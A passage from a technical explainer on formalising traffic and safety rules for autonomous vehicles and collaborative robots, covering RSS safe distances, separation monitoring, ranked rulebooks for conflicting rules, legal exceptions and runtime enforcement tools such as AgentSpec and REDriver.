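If the calculated gap is negative, it counts as zero. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to react, accelerating at 3 metres per second squared during that time, so it covers 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 metres per second. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the gap must be about 43 metres. If the rear car brakes at 8 metres per second squared instead, it needs only 28.9 metres to stop, and the required gap shrinks to about 14 metres.

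German drivers have a rule of thumb, "half the speedometer", that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h.

| Method | Gap at 72 km/h | Gap at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| RSS, rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | 43 m | 114 m |
| RSS, rear car brakes at 8 m/s² | 14 m | 25 m |
| Half the speedometer | 36 m | 65 m |

The rule of thumb always gives the distance a car travels in 1.8 seconds, so it grows in proportion to speed. When the rear car brakes more gently than the front one, the RSS distance grows faster than in proportion to speed, because stopping distance depends on the square of the speed.

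The two RSS rows differ only in the minimum braking that the rear car relies on. A car that relies on 8 m/s² can follow more closely, but it must be able to brake that hard. If it keeps the 14-metre gap and then manages only 4 m/s², perhaps on a wet road, in the worst case it hits the front car with a difference in speed of about 42 km/h. A car that relies on 4 m/s² has far more room, but in dense traffic other drivers will keep moving into its 43-metre gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, since they determine what every driver may expect of the others.

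The required gap also depends on the rear car's assumed speed while it reacts. Rizaldi and colleagues assume in their distance checker that this speed stays constant. With rear braking of 4 m/s² and the other values unchanged, this cuts the gap from 43 metres to 35.

The formula also misses some collisions, because it compares only where the two cars come to rest, and its proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) points out that a rear car with better brakes can hit the front car while both are still braking, even when its calculated stopping point is further back. For example, if the front vehicle is a lorry that can brake at no more than 4 m/s² and the car behind brakes at 8 m/s², with the other numbers as before, the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the car gains about 2.4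 metres on the lorry before slowing to the same speed, so it needs at least that much room. Koopman and colleagues add a term for this case, which the checker that Rizaldi and colleagues proved correct in 2017 already covered.

### Proper response and blame

A car can end up too close to another through no fault of its own, for example when somebody cuts in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore don't simply forbid gaps shorter than d. They prescribe what each car must do once a gap has become unsafe, and call this the proper response. The rear car may accelerate at up to a for ρ seconds, and must then brake at b_r or harder until the distance is safe again. If it is standing still, it must not set off. The front car must not brake harder than b_f. In the notation of the first section, the rear car's main duty is roughly

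G((moving ∧ gap unsafe for the past ρ seconds) ⇒ braking at b_r or harder)

Two cars collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so RSS has a second formula for sideways distance. The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a car drifts towards another beside it, the sideways distance becomes unsafe last, and the drifting car must stop drifting. If a car is catching up with another in the same lane, the lengthwise distance becomes unsafe last, and the car behind must brake.

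Under these definitions, a road user is also responsible for a collision if it failed to respond properly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if everyone responds properly. The proof follows each pair of cars from one safe moment to the next and shows that the proper response ends every dangerous period before contact. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof for the lengthwise direction, made with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

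The promise to a self-driving car's passengers is weaker. It is only that the car will not cause an accident, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop one of them from swerving into it. If another driver responds improperly, the car must still avoid a crash when it can do so without breaking its duties to anyone else. It also must not drive into a vehicle stuck in the junction, even if it has a green light.

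The RSS proof doesn't show that a court would assign blame in the same way. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe RSS as an interpretation of the duty of care, the general obligation in tort law to take reasonable care not to harm others. They concede that the duty's meaning shifts with social norms and court decisions.

### Road users the car cannot see

When a car is waiting to leave a side road, a building may block its view. If the car had to allow for a hidden car approaching at any speed, it could never pull out. RSS therefore lets it rule out as unreasonable any situation in which a hidden road user is outside the speed range set for that place or has reached its position by breaking the proper-response rules. The car must plan for the worst case among the remaining situations.

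The second assumption matters when the car in front suddenly swerves and reveals a stationary vehicle. At 30 metres per second, a car braking at 10 metres per second squared needs 45 metres to stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider it unrealistic to demand that gap on a motorway, so they let the following car assume that the car in front has kept a safe distance of its own. They acknowledge that if this assumption is wrong, the following car may hit the stationary vehicle with nobody clearly responsible.

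The first assumption covers a child behind a parked car, a danger like the one in the Santa Monica collision discussed in a later section. The car may assume that the child will not run out faster than a set limit, which somebody has to choose. Koopman and colleagues would let the limit vary with the circumstances. They note that traffic would stop if cars had to assume that a child was about to run out from behind every parked car. In their sketch, the expected risk is low in the middle of the night and higher when children are nearby, and the car slows to a crawl if a ball rolls into the street.

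The figures for visible pedestrians also need checking. For someone standing in a residential road, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a half-second delay and acceleration and braking of 2 metres per second squared, which gives a zone of 50 centimetres around the person. For someone running at 10 km/h, they give roughly 15 metres with the same parameters, but the same arithmetic gives only about 5 metres.

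The standards body IEEE has tried to make such assumptions explicit. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) uses the example of whether a driver would expect a pedestrian walking beside the road to jump sideways into traffic at any moment. The standard itself, IEEE 2846, appeared in April 2022. For a set of scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users that developers must consider when they build a safety model. It is not tied to RSS. According to IEEE's working group, it does not cover errors in perception or prediction, and it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

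A companion document, IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024), explains how to choose and validate values for the assumptions. IEEE has also approved an amendment to the standard itself, 2846a-2025, which the working group listed as awaiting publication in mid-2026. A developer who follows these documents has stated the assumptions openly, but the assumptions may still be wrong.

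### Hills, ice, sensors and other drivers

Koopman and colleagues have written the most detailed critique of RSS. Intel, Mobileye's parent company, paid for the work and employed one of the three authors, so commercial rivalry doesn't explain their objections.

The safe distance also depends on the road. On a 10 per cent downhill gradient, gravity reduces each car's braking by about 1 metre per second squared. In the worked example, the rear car then brakes at 3 instead of 4 and the front car at 7 instead of 8, and the safe distance rises from 43 metres to nearly 60. On a bend, the tyres use part of their grip to turn the car and have less left for braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues partly account for such differences by allowing different parameters for wet roads, ice and snow. The car must then know which conditions apply, and these can differ between the two cars. Koopman and colleagues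 describe a front car braking on a cleared tyre track while the car behind has its wheels on ice just beside it.

The safe distance depends heavily on how hard the rear car can brake. For two cars at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with a front car that can brake at up to 1 g, the safe distance is about 40 metres if the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more. If the rear car is on ice and may manage only 0.05 g, the distance is 695 metres. No developer could use 695 metres all year round, but 40 metres is far too short on ice.

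One solution is to divide a vehicle's operating conditions into many small sets, such as "flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 miles per hour", and calculate the worst case for each. Near a bridge in freezing weather, the car would switch to a more cautious set before it detected any ice. Proponents admit that this can look like moving the uncertainty around, because the proof now depends on the car having picked the right set. But engineers can test each set on a track at its calculated worst case, and the uncertain part of the argument is confined to the choice of set.

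*VLM-CASE* (2026) adjusts the distance continuously instead. It caps the rear car's assumed braking at what the road surface's reported friction allows, and adds a margin that grows with speed and as visibility worsens. The margin is zero in perfect visibility. If the formula's exponent is set to one half, losing a quarter of full visibility adds half of the maximum margin. A vision-language model estimates the conditions from camera images, so if it classifies ice as wet asphalt, the calculated distance is too short.

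Measurement error is a separate problem, though small errors have a limited effect. If the front car in the worked example is travelling at 19 metres per second when the sensors report 20, the required gap grows by only about 2.4 metres. But if perception misses the vehicle ahead entirely, *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes, nothing guarantees that the car will keep its distance from it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that planning and sensing need separate safety arguments, and that at least two independent sensing systems should be able to detect any object. Separating the arguments is fair, but it leaves sensing outside the proof, and two systems are not independent if the same fog makes both fail. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, also cites a variant called PURSS that takes perceptual uncertainty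 into account.

Other road users may also break the assumptions, as when a front car hits a fallen boulder and stops far more abruptly than any brakes allow. To be safe if the front car stops instantly, the rear car in the worked example would need 68 metres instead of 43. Assuming a higher braking rate for the front car covers more cases but makes driving more defensive, and at an infinite rate, every car ahead counts as a stationary obstacle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this trade-off. When the front car brakes harder than assumed, they rely on the duty to evade where possible and on the rule that blame falls on whoever broke the assumptions, which may satisfy an insurer but doesn't make a crash less harmful to passengers.

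The formula can also be too strict. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous test scenarios, describes RSS distances as intentionally conservative. That suits a car on the road but is unhelpful for finding situations that are only just survivable, so *ScenePilot* uses a shorter limit that assumes vehicles react instantly and brake as hard as they can. Even a car inside that limit may escape by steering, so a breach of RSS is a warning that a crash is possible but does not show that one was close.

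### Robots working near people

Factories use a similar calculation, called speed and separation monitoring, for robot arms that share a workspace with people. The robot must be able to stop before it touches anyone. The required distance, the protective separation distance S_p, is a sum:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person can travel while the robot reacts and stops. S_r is how far the robot travels while reacting, and S_s is its stopping distance. C allows for a hand or arm reaching into the monitored area before the sensor registers it. Z_d and Z_r cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

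*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives realistic values for a small robot arm. The person approaches at up to 0.8 metres per second, and the robot moves at up to 0.3 metres per second. The robot takes 0.08 seconds to react and 0.15 seconds to stop.

| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel, S_h | 0.8 × (0.08 + 0.15) | 18.4 cm |
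| Robot's travel while reacting, S_r | 0.3 × 0.08 | 2.4 cm |
| Robot's stopping distance, S_s | ½ × 0.3 × 0.15, assuming constant braking | 2.3 cm |
| Intrusion allowance, C | | 8 cm |
| Position errors, Z_d and Z_r | 2 + 2 | 4 cm |
| Protective separation distance, S_p | | about 35 cm |

The person's movement accounts for more than half of the distance. If the person walks briskly, at 1.6 metres per second, the first term doubles and the total rises to about 53 centimetres. The robot's speed has a smaller effect, but it is the only quantity the robot controls. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) therefore uses the same condition to calculate the highest speed that is safe at the current distance. With the values above, and braking at a constant 2 metres per second squared, the arm may move towards the person at about 1.1 metres per second from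 one metre away, 0.5 from 50 centimetres and 0.3 from 35 centimetres, and it must be stationary at 18 centimetres.

Robot installations often use a simpler method than the full calculation. In the robot cells described in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at normal speed while both are clear, slows in proportion as a person crosses the warning field, and stops when the person enters the protective field. Reducing speed in a straight line with distance makes the robot slightly slower than necessary. In the example, a line from standstill at 18 centimetres to 1.1 metres per second at one metre gives about 0.4 metres per second at 50 centimetres, where the full calculation allows 0.5. If the line's two endpoints are correct, it never exceeds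 the speed that the full calculation allows.

The current edition of the governing standard, ISO 10218, dates from 2025. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) previously kept the separation formula in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, which several recent papers still cite. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the new edition moves the formula into Annex L, which is normative (part of the requirements). The new edition also ties the monitoring more closely to the reliability of the safety functions that carry it out. The second part of the standard, on robot applications and cells, excludes applications that the public or non-working adults can access (ISO, 2025), so compliance with it does not cover a robot in someone's home.

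Critics of the method mostly complain about unnecessary stops. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, attribute these to the usual assumption that a person keeps moving at a constant velocity, which can make the robot stop needlessly for someone who is already slowing down. They use the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest distance between them while the robot stops. They tested two versions on an industrial arm, and the second followed the planned path with 63 per cent less error on average than the first. That figure doesn't measure the gain over standard monitoring. A prediction from acceleration can fail when a person who was slowing down suddenly lunges forward.

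### What both guarantees depend on

The robot formula is stricter than RSS in one respect. RSS subtracts the distance the front car needs to stop, which assumes that the other driver brakes no harder than b_f. The robot formula instead assumes that the person keeps walking towards the robot until it has stopped. It also includes separate terms for measurement errors, which the original RSS formula lacks. Even so, it guarantees only that the robot will have stopped before contact, so a person can still walk into a stationary arm.

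Both guarantees hold only while the assumed numbers are true. If someone runs at the robot in the example at 2 metres per second instead of 0.8, 35 centimetres is too short a distance for the arm to stop before they reach it. A monitor set to 0.8 would have reported that distance as safe a moment earlier. Similarly, a car's monitor set for dry-road braking of 8 metres per second squared would report that 14 metres behind another car is a safe distance, even on a wet road.

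## What happens when rules conflict or have exceptions?

A delivery truck stops in a narrow street and blocks its lane for 90 seconds. A solid line, which vehicles are not allowed to cross, separates the lane from oncoming traffic. A self-driving car that comes up behind the truck can wait and hold up everyone behind it, or it can break the rule and cross the line to drive round the truck.

Suppose an engineer has written the two duties as

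G ¬over the line

F[0,60] past the truck

where 60 seconds is an invented limit on how long a car may hold up traffic. Checkers normally join rules with "and", but no trace can satisfy both of these. A car that never crosses the line is still behind the truck after 60 seconds, and a car that has got past by then has crossed the line. A planner that looks for a trajectory satisfying every rule therefore finds nothing. If its fallback is to stand still, the car waits, although nobody decided that the line matters more than the traffic.

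Choosing the trajectory with the highest robustness score doesn't solve the problem, because it means comparing metres with seconds. Suppose passing the truck takes the car 1.2 metres over the line and scores −1.2, while waiting gets it past the truck 30 seconds late and scores −30. Passing has the higher score, but if the engineer measures lateness in minutes, waiting scores −0.5 and is chosen instead.

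### Rulebooks

A rulebook ranks the rules instead of joining them. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, introduced the idea in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule gives every possible course of events a violation score, which is zero if the car complied and higher for worse violations. Rulebooks have no category for impossible situations, because a moving car has to do something even if every option is bad.

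The choice of score determines what the car does once it has to break a rule. If a 45 km/h speed limit scores 1 for any excess, a car that has broken it once can't improve its score by slowing down again. Censi and colleagues therefore suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, perhaps multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a crash still brakes as hard as it can. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) scores lane keeping by the furthest distance the car reaches into the next lane. Like any score based on the worst moment, this doesn't measure how long the car stays in that lane.

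A rulebook can rank one rule above another, rank them equally, or leave their order unspecified. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

Censi and colleagues apply this to an obstacle that leaves just enough room to squeeze past.

| Trajectory | Blocked? | Leaves the lane? | Too close to the obstacle? |
|---|---|---|---|
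| a: stops behind the obstacle | Yes | No | Yes |
| b: squeezes past inside the lane | No | No | Yes |
| c: swings out | No | Yes | No |
| d: swings out on a longer path | No | Yes | No |

The rule against being blocked ranks highest and the rule on path length ranks lowest. Lane keeping and clearance are in between, with neither ranked above the other. Trajectory a comes last because it is the only one that is blocked, and c beats d because it is shorter. The rulebook doesn't rank b against c because neither is blocked, b does better on lane keeping, and c does better on clearance.

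Developers have to decide which rule takes priority before the car can drive. If lane keeping outranks clearance, the car stays in its lane and passes close to the obstacle, whereas the reverse order makes it leave the lane to give the obstacle more room. Censi and colleagues obtained both results from the planner for their research car, a Renault Zoe, by swapping the two rules. When a delivery truck leaves no room to pass within the lane, the decision depends on whether the rule against being blocked outranks the rule against crossing the line.

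The gaps are deliberate and would let a regulator publish an incomplete rulebook with the choices that matter most to the public, leaving manufacturers to fill in the rest. Censi and colleagues prove that manufacturers can rank two unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank into a suitable combined score, or add a new rule below all the others without reversing any preference the original rulebook settled. Adding a rule higher up can reverse those preferences. This limits the method's use for local law, because a state adding a duty to stop for school buses would be unlikely to rank it below passenger comfort.

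### When two rules have the same rank

*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) ranks every rule, so any two rules either share a rank or one outranks the other. In its example, clearance from parked vehicles ranks highest, lane keeping and the speed limit share the middle rank, and comfort ranks lowest. Every score lies between 0 and 1.

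Of three possible trajectories, a ranks last because it is the only one that breaks the clearance rule. Trajectories b and c each break at least one middle-ranked rule, so the comparison between them uses the larger of each one's violation scores in that rank. That score is 0.1 for b and 0.4 for c, so b ranks first. Comfort would matter only if those two scores were equal.

The result depends on the scale used for the scores. Suppose c's 0.4 came from exceeding the speed limit by 8 km/h, on a scale where 20 km/h counts as 1. On a scale where 100 km/h counts as 1, the same driving would score 0.08, and c would beat b. Ranking removes the problem of seconds and minutes between ranks, but the problem remains within a rank.

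Xiao and colleagues use the same comparison to judge a completed drive. Their software searches for a better trajectory than the one the car took and fails the car if it finds one. A car that went 1.2 metres over the line to pass the truck would fail if one metre would have been enough. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the test may therefore reject too many drives, and they suggest adding a "provisional pass" that leads to further investigation.

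### Planning the least bad violation

Once the ranking is complete, a planner can use lexicographic order to choose between trajectories. It compares two trajectories on the highest-ranked rule first and moves to the next rule only if they tie. The planner therefore keeps the higher rules where it can and breaks the lower ones as little as possible.

To handle conflicts between ranked rules, a planner can first look for a trajectory that satisfies every rule. If none exists, it relaxes the lowest rank. If there is still no trajectory, it tries relaxing other combinations of ranks, leaving the highest until last. Xiao and colleagues use this method. Three ranks give eight combinations to try, and each further rank doubles the number.

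A newer method, presented in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026), avoids these repeated attempts by turning the whole ranking into a single number for the planner to minimise. In the paper's main example, which closely resembles the delivery truck case, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. The rules, from highest to lowest priority, are to avoid collisions, make progress and stay in the lane.

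| What the car does | Collision | Progress | Lane | Combined number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Passes, gets furthest, does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in its lane without colliding | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The combined number is 32 times the collision score, plus 4 times the progress score, plus the lane score. The lane score is at most 3 and the progress score is at most 6, so no violation of a lower rule can outweigh an extra point on a higher one. The planner picks the first row. If lane keeping outranked progress, it would pick the fourth row and the car would stay behind the vehicle.

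The scores are whole numbers because Halder and colleagues sort violations into bands. Without bands, a tiny difference on a high-ranked rule would outweigh any difference on lower-ranked rules. For example, a trajectory that scores 3.005 on one rule and 100 on the next would beat one that scores 3.006 and 2. Bands treat such near-equal values as ties, but they can reverse the order that exact scores would give. In the table, the car in the third row makes slightly more progress than the one in the second, so it would win on exact scores. But both cars fall in the same progress band, so the car in the second row wins on lane keeping.

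The cars in the first two rows go equally far over the line, so they would have the same standard robustness even though only one returns. Halder and colleagues correct this by adding the duration of a violation to its size. In a simulated junction, a measure that counted only duration let the car drive off the road and not return.

They also tested a ranked list of 12 rules, with collision avoidance near the top, giving way to an ambulance third, and keeping to a schedule last. In the junction run, the car moved aside for an ambulance, returned to its lane and then braked hard for a driver who cut in front of it. In 1,750 simulated scenarios, planning with the new method took 0.38 seconds on average. Solving one rule at a time took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51.3 per cent of the scenarios. That comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, because the slower method ran on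 the same solver, which discarded any sample that fell short on a higher rule.

Even 0.38 seconds is too long, because the test set-up needs a new plan every 0.2 seconds. A simulation can pause while the computer finishes the plan, which isn't possible in real traffic. Halder and colleagues have not yet tested the planner on real roads.

Their 12-rule list would also keep the car behind the delivery truck. Lane keeping is the sixth rule, and the tenth, on maintaining traffic flow, doesn't apply behind a slow vehicle in the same lane. Waiting therefore breaks only the schedule rule. The car does the opposite in the broken-down-vehicle example, and someone reading the list could easily miss this difference.

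### Does one order suit every situation?

ScenicRules, a benchmark by Chang and colleagues, tests whether a ranking of rules agrees with people's judgements. Its 19 rules allow more than 10³⁵ possible orders, so it sorts the rules into seven groups and ranks the groups. By default, rules that directly protect road users come first, rules on keeping to the road come second, and rules on progress and passenger comfort come last.

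Chang and colleagues argue that the order of priority among rules should change with the situation. For example, an ambulance on duty might put progress above the road rules, and a car with weak brakes should give more priority to keeping its distance. Their default order agreed with about 81 per cent of the choices in the Reasonable Crowd dataset, in which people chose between pairs of trajectories in 92 scenarios. Selecting a separate order for each scenario raised agreement to between 85 and 86 per cent.

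A fixed order of rules can fail, as in one scenario where several pedestrians come close to the car. The default order favours an evasive manoeuvre, such as a lane change, to give them more room, but most people preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the lack of space. Scoring the car's own violations separately from those caused by other people might have fixed this without changing the order.

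The improvement of about five percentage points is weak evidence that the order must vary. Chang and colleagues appear to have scored each scenario's order on the same human choices they used to select it, so part of the gain may not carry over to new choices. Their best result, just under 86 per cent, is the most any ranking of these groups could achieve on this data with the safety group fixed at the top. The remaining 14 per cent of choices must have another explanation, such as badly designed rules or disagreement between people. The median participant agreed with the overall preference only about 84 per cent of the time.

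How a rule is defined can matter as much as how it is ranked. By default, a car breaks the rule on keeping to the correct side as soon as any part of it crosses to the other side. When Chang and colleagues counted only the car's centre, 69 of the rulebook's preferences changed and agreement fell from 81 to 79 per cent.

A ranking also makes test results more informative. Chang and colleagues ran two driving programs through near-accident scenarios based on Californian collision reports. In the scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists, a program that follows a set path broke at least one rule in 99 per cent of runs, and a program trained by trial and error did so in 97 per cent. These figures are a poor measure of danger, because breaking any rule counts, even one about comfort. When violations of higher-ranked rules count for more, the path-following program scores 0.47 on a scale from 0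 to 1 and the trained one 0.25, so the path-following program's failures were considerably more serious.

### Writing exceptions into the rules

A rulebook treats crossing the line as a violation that the car should sometimes accept, but under the law it is often not a violation. Under Rule 129 of the UK Highway Code, a driver may cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if this is necessary and the road is clear. With that exception, the car behind the truck can satisfy both duties as long as the road clears in time. The German duty not to impede traffic also has an exception, for drivers who have a good reason, which the motorway formula discussed earlier leaves out. Some rules therefore conflict only because an engineer translated the duty without its exception.

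An engineer can write the exception into the formula:

G(over the line ⇒ (passing a stationary vehicle ∧ necessary ∧ road clear))

Kumar Manas and Adrian Paschke work on exceptions of this kind in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2023). The 12-rule list also includes an exception to its rule on following distance, which does not apply for two seconds after another vehicle cuts in, because the driver behind needs time to restore the gap.

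This approach is precise, but it becomes unwieldy as exceptions accumulate. Halder and colleagues consider it cumbersome, and often intractable, to list every combination of conflicting rules in advance. The exceptions also contain words, such as "necessary", that need thresholds. A parked truck and a vehicle queuing at a red light are both stationary, so the threshold for "necessary" has to separate the parked truck from a vehicle that is about to move.

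Defeasible logic keeps the exceptions separate by letting each rule hold by default unless a stronger rule overrides it. Deontic logic distinguishes what a driver must do, must not do and may do. That distinction would help with the Chinese traffic-light provision in the second section, where the formula turned permissions into duties. Hanif Bhuiyan, Guido Governatori and colleagues combined the two logics in defeasible deontic logic to encode overtaking rules from Queensland, Australia.

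Under the StVO, for example, a police officer's instructions take precedence over all other rules, but they do not release the driver from the duty of care. A simple version of this needs three rules, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| If | Then the car |
|---|---|
| The light is red | Must not cross the stop line |
| An officer waves the car on | Must proceed |
| A person is in the car's path | Must not proceed |

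At a red light with no officer, only the red-light rule applies, so the car stops. If an officer waves it on, the officer rule defeats the red-light rule and the car must go. If a pedestrian then steps out, the pedestrian rule defeats the officer rule and the car must wait. The red-light rule doesn't have to mention the officer, and it applies again as soon as the officer stops signalling. If two rules conflict and nobody has said which is stronger, a defeasible logic normally draws neither conclusion, which leaves the same kind of gap as an unranked pair of rules in a rulebook.

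Here, too, the result depends on what the car perceives. If it misses an officer's signal, it will stay stopped at a red light when it is being waved through or, more dangerously, drive into the junction on a green light when the officer is holding up traffic.

Emergency vehicles show the difference between ranking rules and making exceptions to them. If an ambulance's rulebook ranks progress above the road rules, strict lexicographic order lets it drive against the traffic to save one second, provided it breaks no higher rule. The Australian Road Rules instead exempt the driver of an emergency vehicle from a rule only if the driver takes reasonable care and it is reasonable that the rule should not apply. The vehicle must normally also be showing its flashing lights or sounding its alarm. This narrower exemption is closer to what people want from an ambulance, but "reasonable" is as hard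 to turn into a formula here as elsewhere.

The two methods work well together. An exception determines whether the car may cross the line, but it allows the car to swing out by three metres as well as by one. Minimising a violation score can then keep the manoeuvre as short and narrow as possible.

### Who may set the order?

Censi and colleagues argue that national and global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate. NuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules, but Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They would sort these into about a dozen groups, with human safety at the top, and they consider the order of the other groups open to discussion.

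One of their own experiments supports the case for public control. A car travelling at 9.5 metres per second suddenly detects two vehicles about 12 metres ahead. One is driving the wrong way in the car's lane, and the other is in the opposite lane. The planner is limited to moderate braking, so it can't avoid a crash. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more distance to slow down. If collisions that are the car's fault count as worse, it stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

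Ranking collisions by fault helps a manufacturer limit its liability, although the impact is harder. The ranking can also be defended morally, because the driver in the opposite lane did nothing wrong. A company with a financial interest in the ranking shouldn't decide it alone.

The published priority orders differ on whether the car should go around the delivery truck or wait. It would go around under the obstacle example by Censi and colleagues and the broken-down-vehicle example, but wait under the 12-rule list and the ScenicRules default. All four are illustrations or starting points, and none has legal authority.

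A ranking also does not make a violation lawful. If the law contains an exception, the car can use it. If it doesn't, a court might excuse a swerve that saves a life, but it is unlikely to accept that a 90-second delay justified crossing a solid line. A ranked list is also evidence that the company foresaw the violation and planned for it, and there is usually no such evidence against a human driver who crosses on impulse. But a regulator can inspect the list and object to it before the car reaches the road. How strictly the regulator judges the car depends on the standard of driving it applies, which a later section covers.

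Halder and colleagues want a human operator or an automated verification system to approve each planned violation. If either refuses, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. A car waiting behind a delivery truck has time to ask a person, but in an emergency an automated system would have to decide, and someone would also have to choose its criteria for acceptable violations.

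Studies of human judgement might be a fairer source for the order than companies or officials, but the Reasonable Crowd comparison can't show whether people would rather wait behind the truck or cross the line. Chang and colleagues had to leave out the progress rule because of limitations in the data.

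## How are rules enforced while the agent is moving?

A ranking of rules determines which one takes priority when rules conflict, but software must still apply it while the vehicle is moving. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, so the software may have only a second or two to detect a coming violation and prevent it. Researchers have developed three families of methods for this.

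| Family | What the software does | When it acts | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger rules | Waits for an event, checks conditions and applies a fixed response | Once the conditions are true | That the response follows, whether or not it helps |
| Prediction | Estimates how close the car will come to a violation | When the estimate crosses a threshold | Nothing certain, because the estimate can be wrong |
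| Verified planning | Rejects any plan that the car could not end safely | Before the car carries out the plan | That the car causes no collision, if its assumptions about other road users hold |

### Trigger rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) present a language for writing if-then rules in *AgentSpec*. They designed it for software agents that use a large language model to make decisions, and also connected it to Apollo, the driving platform mentioned in earlier sections. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as a red light coming into view, rain starting or any change in the agent's state. The check is a list of conditions that must all be true for the enforcement to apply. The enforcement is one or more interventions.

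A rule can trigger four kinds of intervention: stopping the agent, asking a person for permission, having the language model re-examine its plan, or carrying out a predefined action. Asking a person rarely suits a moving car, because at 50 km/h it travels 28 metres in the two seconds someone might need to read the question.

Wang and colleagues give an example of a rule that uses predefined actions and is meant to prevent collisions. Whenever the car's state changes, the rule checks whether the vehicle in front is closer than 10 metres. If so, it sets the following distance to 10 metres, the distance for giving way to 15 metres and the distance for overtaking to 20 metres, and it sets the car to stop 10 metres short of obstacles. These are settings in Apollo's planner, which then chooses a new path and speed, so the rule never operates the brakes itself.

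This is gentler than an emergency stop, but it can come too late. If the vehicle in front is stationary, a rule that triggers at 10 metres can't prevent a crash at 50 km/h, because stopping takes 12 metres even with hard braking. If the planner and brakes take half a second to respond, the rule works only below about 33 km/h. A larger fixed distance would help at high speed but would trigger the rule constantly in town. Because the conditions are ordinary program code, a developer could replace the 10 metres with a distance that depends on speed, such as the RSS distance.

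The checks take very little time. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 1.42 milliseconds to read in a rule. Evaluating its conditions took 2.83 milliseconds for agents that run code and 1.11 for household robots. They give no figure for driving, but at 50 km/h a car moves only about 4 centimetres in 3 milliseconds. The more important delay comes afterwards, while the car replans and brakes. In the driving tests, every run with hand-written rules complied with the law, a result that a later section examines.

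### Repairing a plan before the car follows it

A driving system plans several seconds ahead, so a checker can look for violations in the plan before they happen. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) does this for Apollo, using the formulas from LawBreaker, the same group's earlier system. REDriver sits between the planner and the control software. It combines the planned path with Apollo's predictions about vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights to produce a trace of the near future. It then calculates how robustly that trace satisfies the rules and changes the plan if the robustness falls below a threshold.

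In the paper's main example, the threshold is 10 and a car is 44 metres from a stop line. Apollo predicts that the light will be red in eight seconds, by which time the car would be just past the line.

| Time (s) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned distance to the line (m) | 44 | 30.66 | 19.17 | 8.15 | −0.75 |
| Robustness of the plan up to this point | 42 | 28.66 | 17.17 | 6.15 | 0 |

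The rule applies within 2 metres of the line, so the robustness equals the distance minus 2 until the car gets that close. The robustness first falls below 10 at six seconds. REDriver then calculates a gradient for each quantity at that moment, which measures how much a slight change in that quantity would change the robustness. The minimums and maximums in the robustness formula are awkward to differentiate, so REDriver uses smooth approximations of them.

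The distances to the stop line and to the junction each have a gradient of 0.5, far larger than any other. The robustness is 3.85 below the threshold, and 3.85 divided by 0.5 is 7.7, so REDriver moves the car's planned position at the six-second mark back by 7.7 metres. Both distances increase by that amount, so the robustness rises by 7.7, to 13.85. If the move lowered the robustness instead, REDriver would keep halving the move until the robustness improved.

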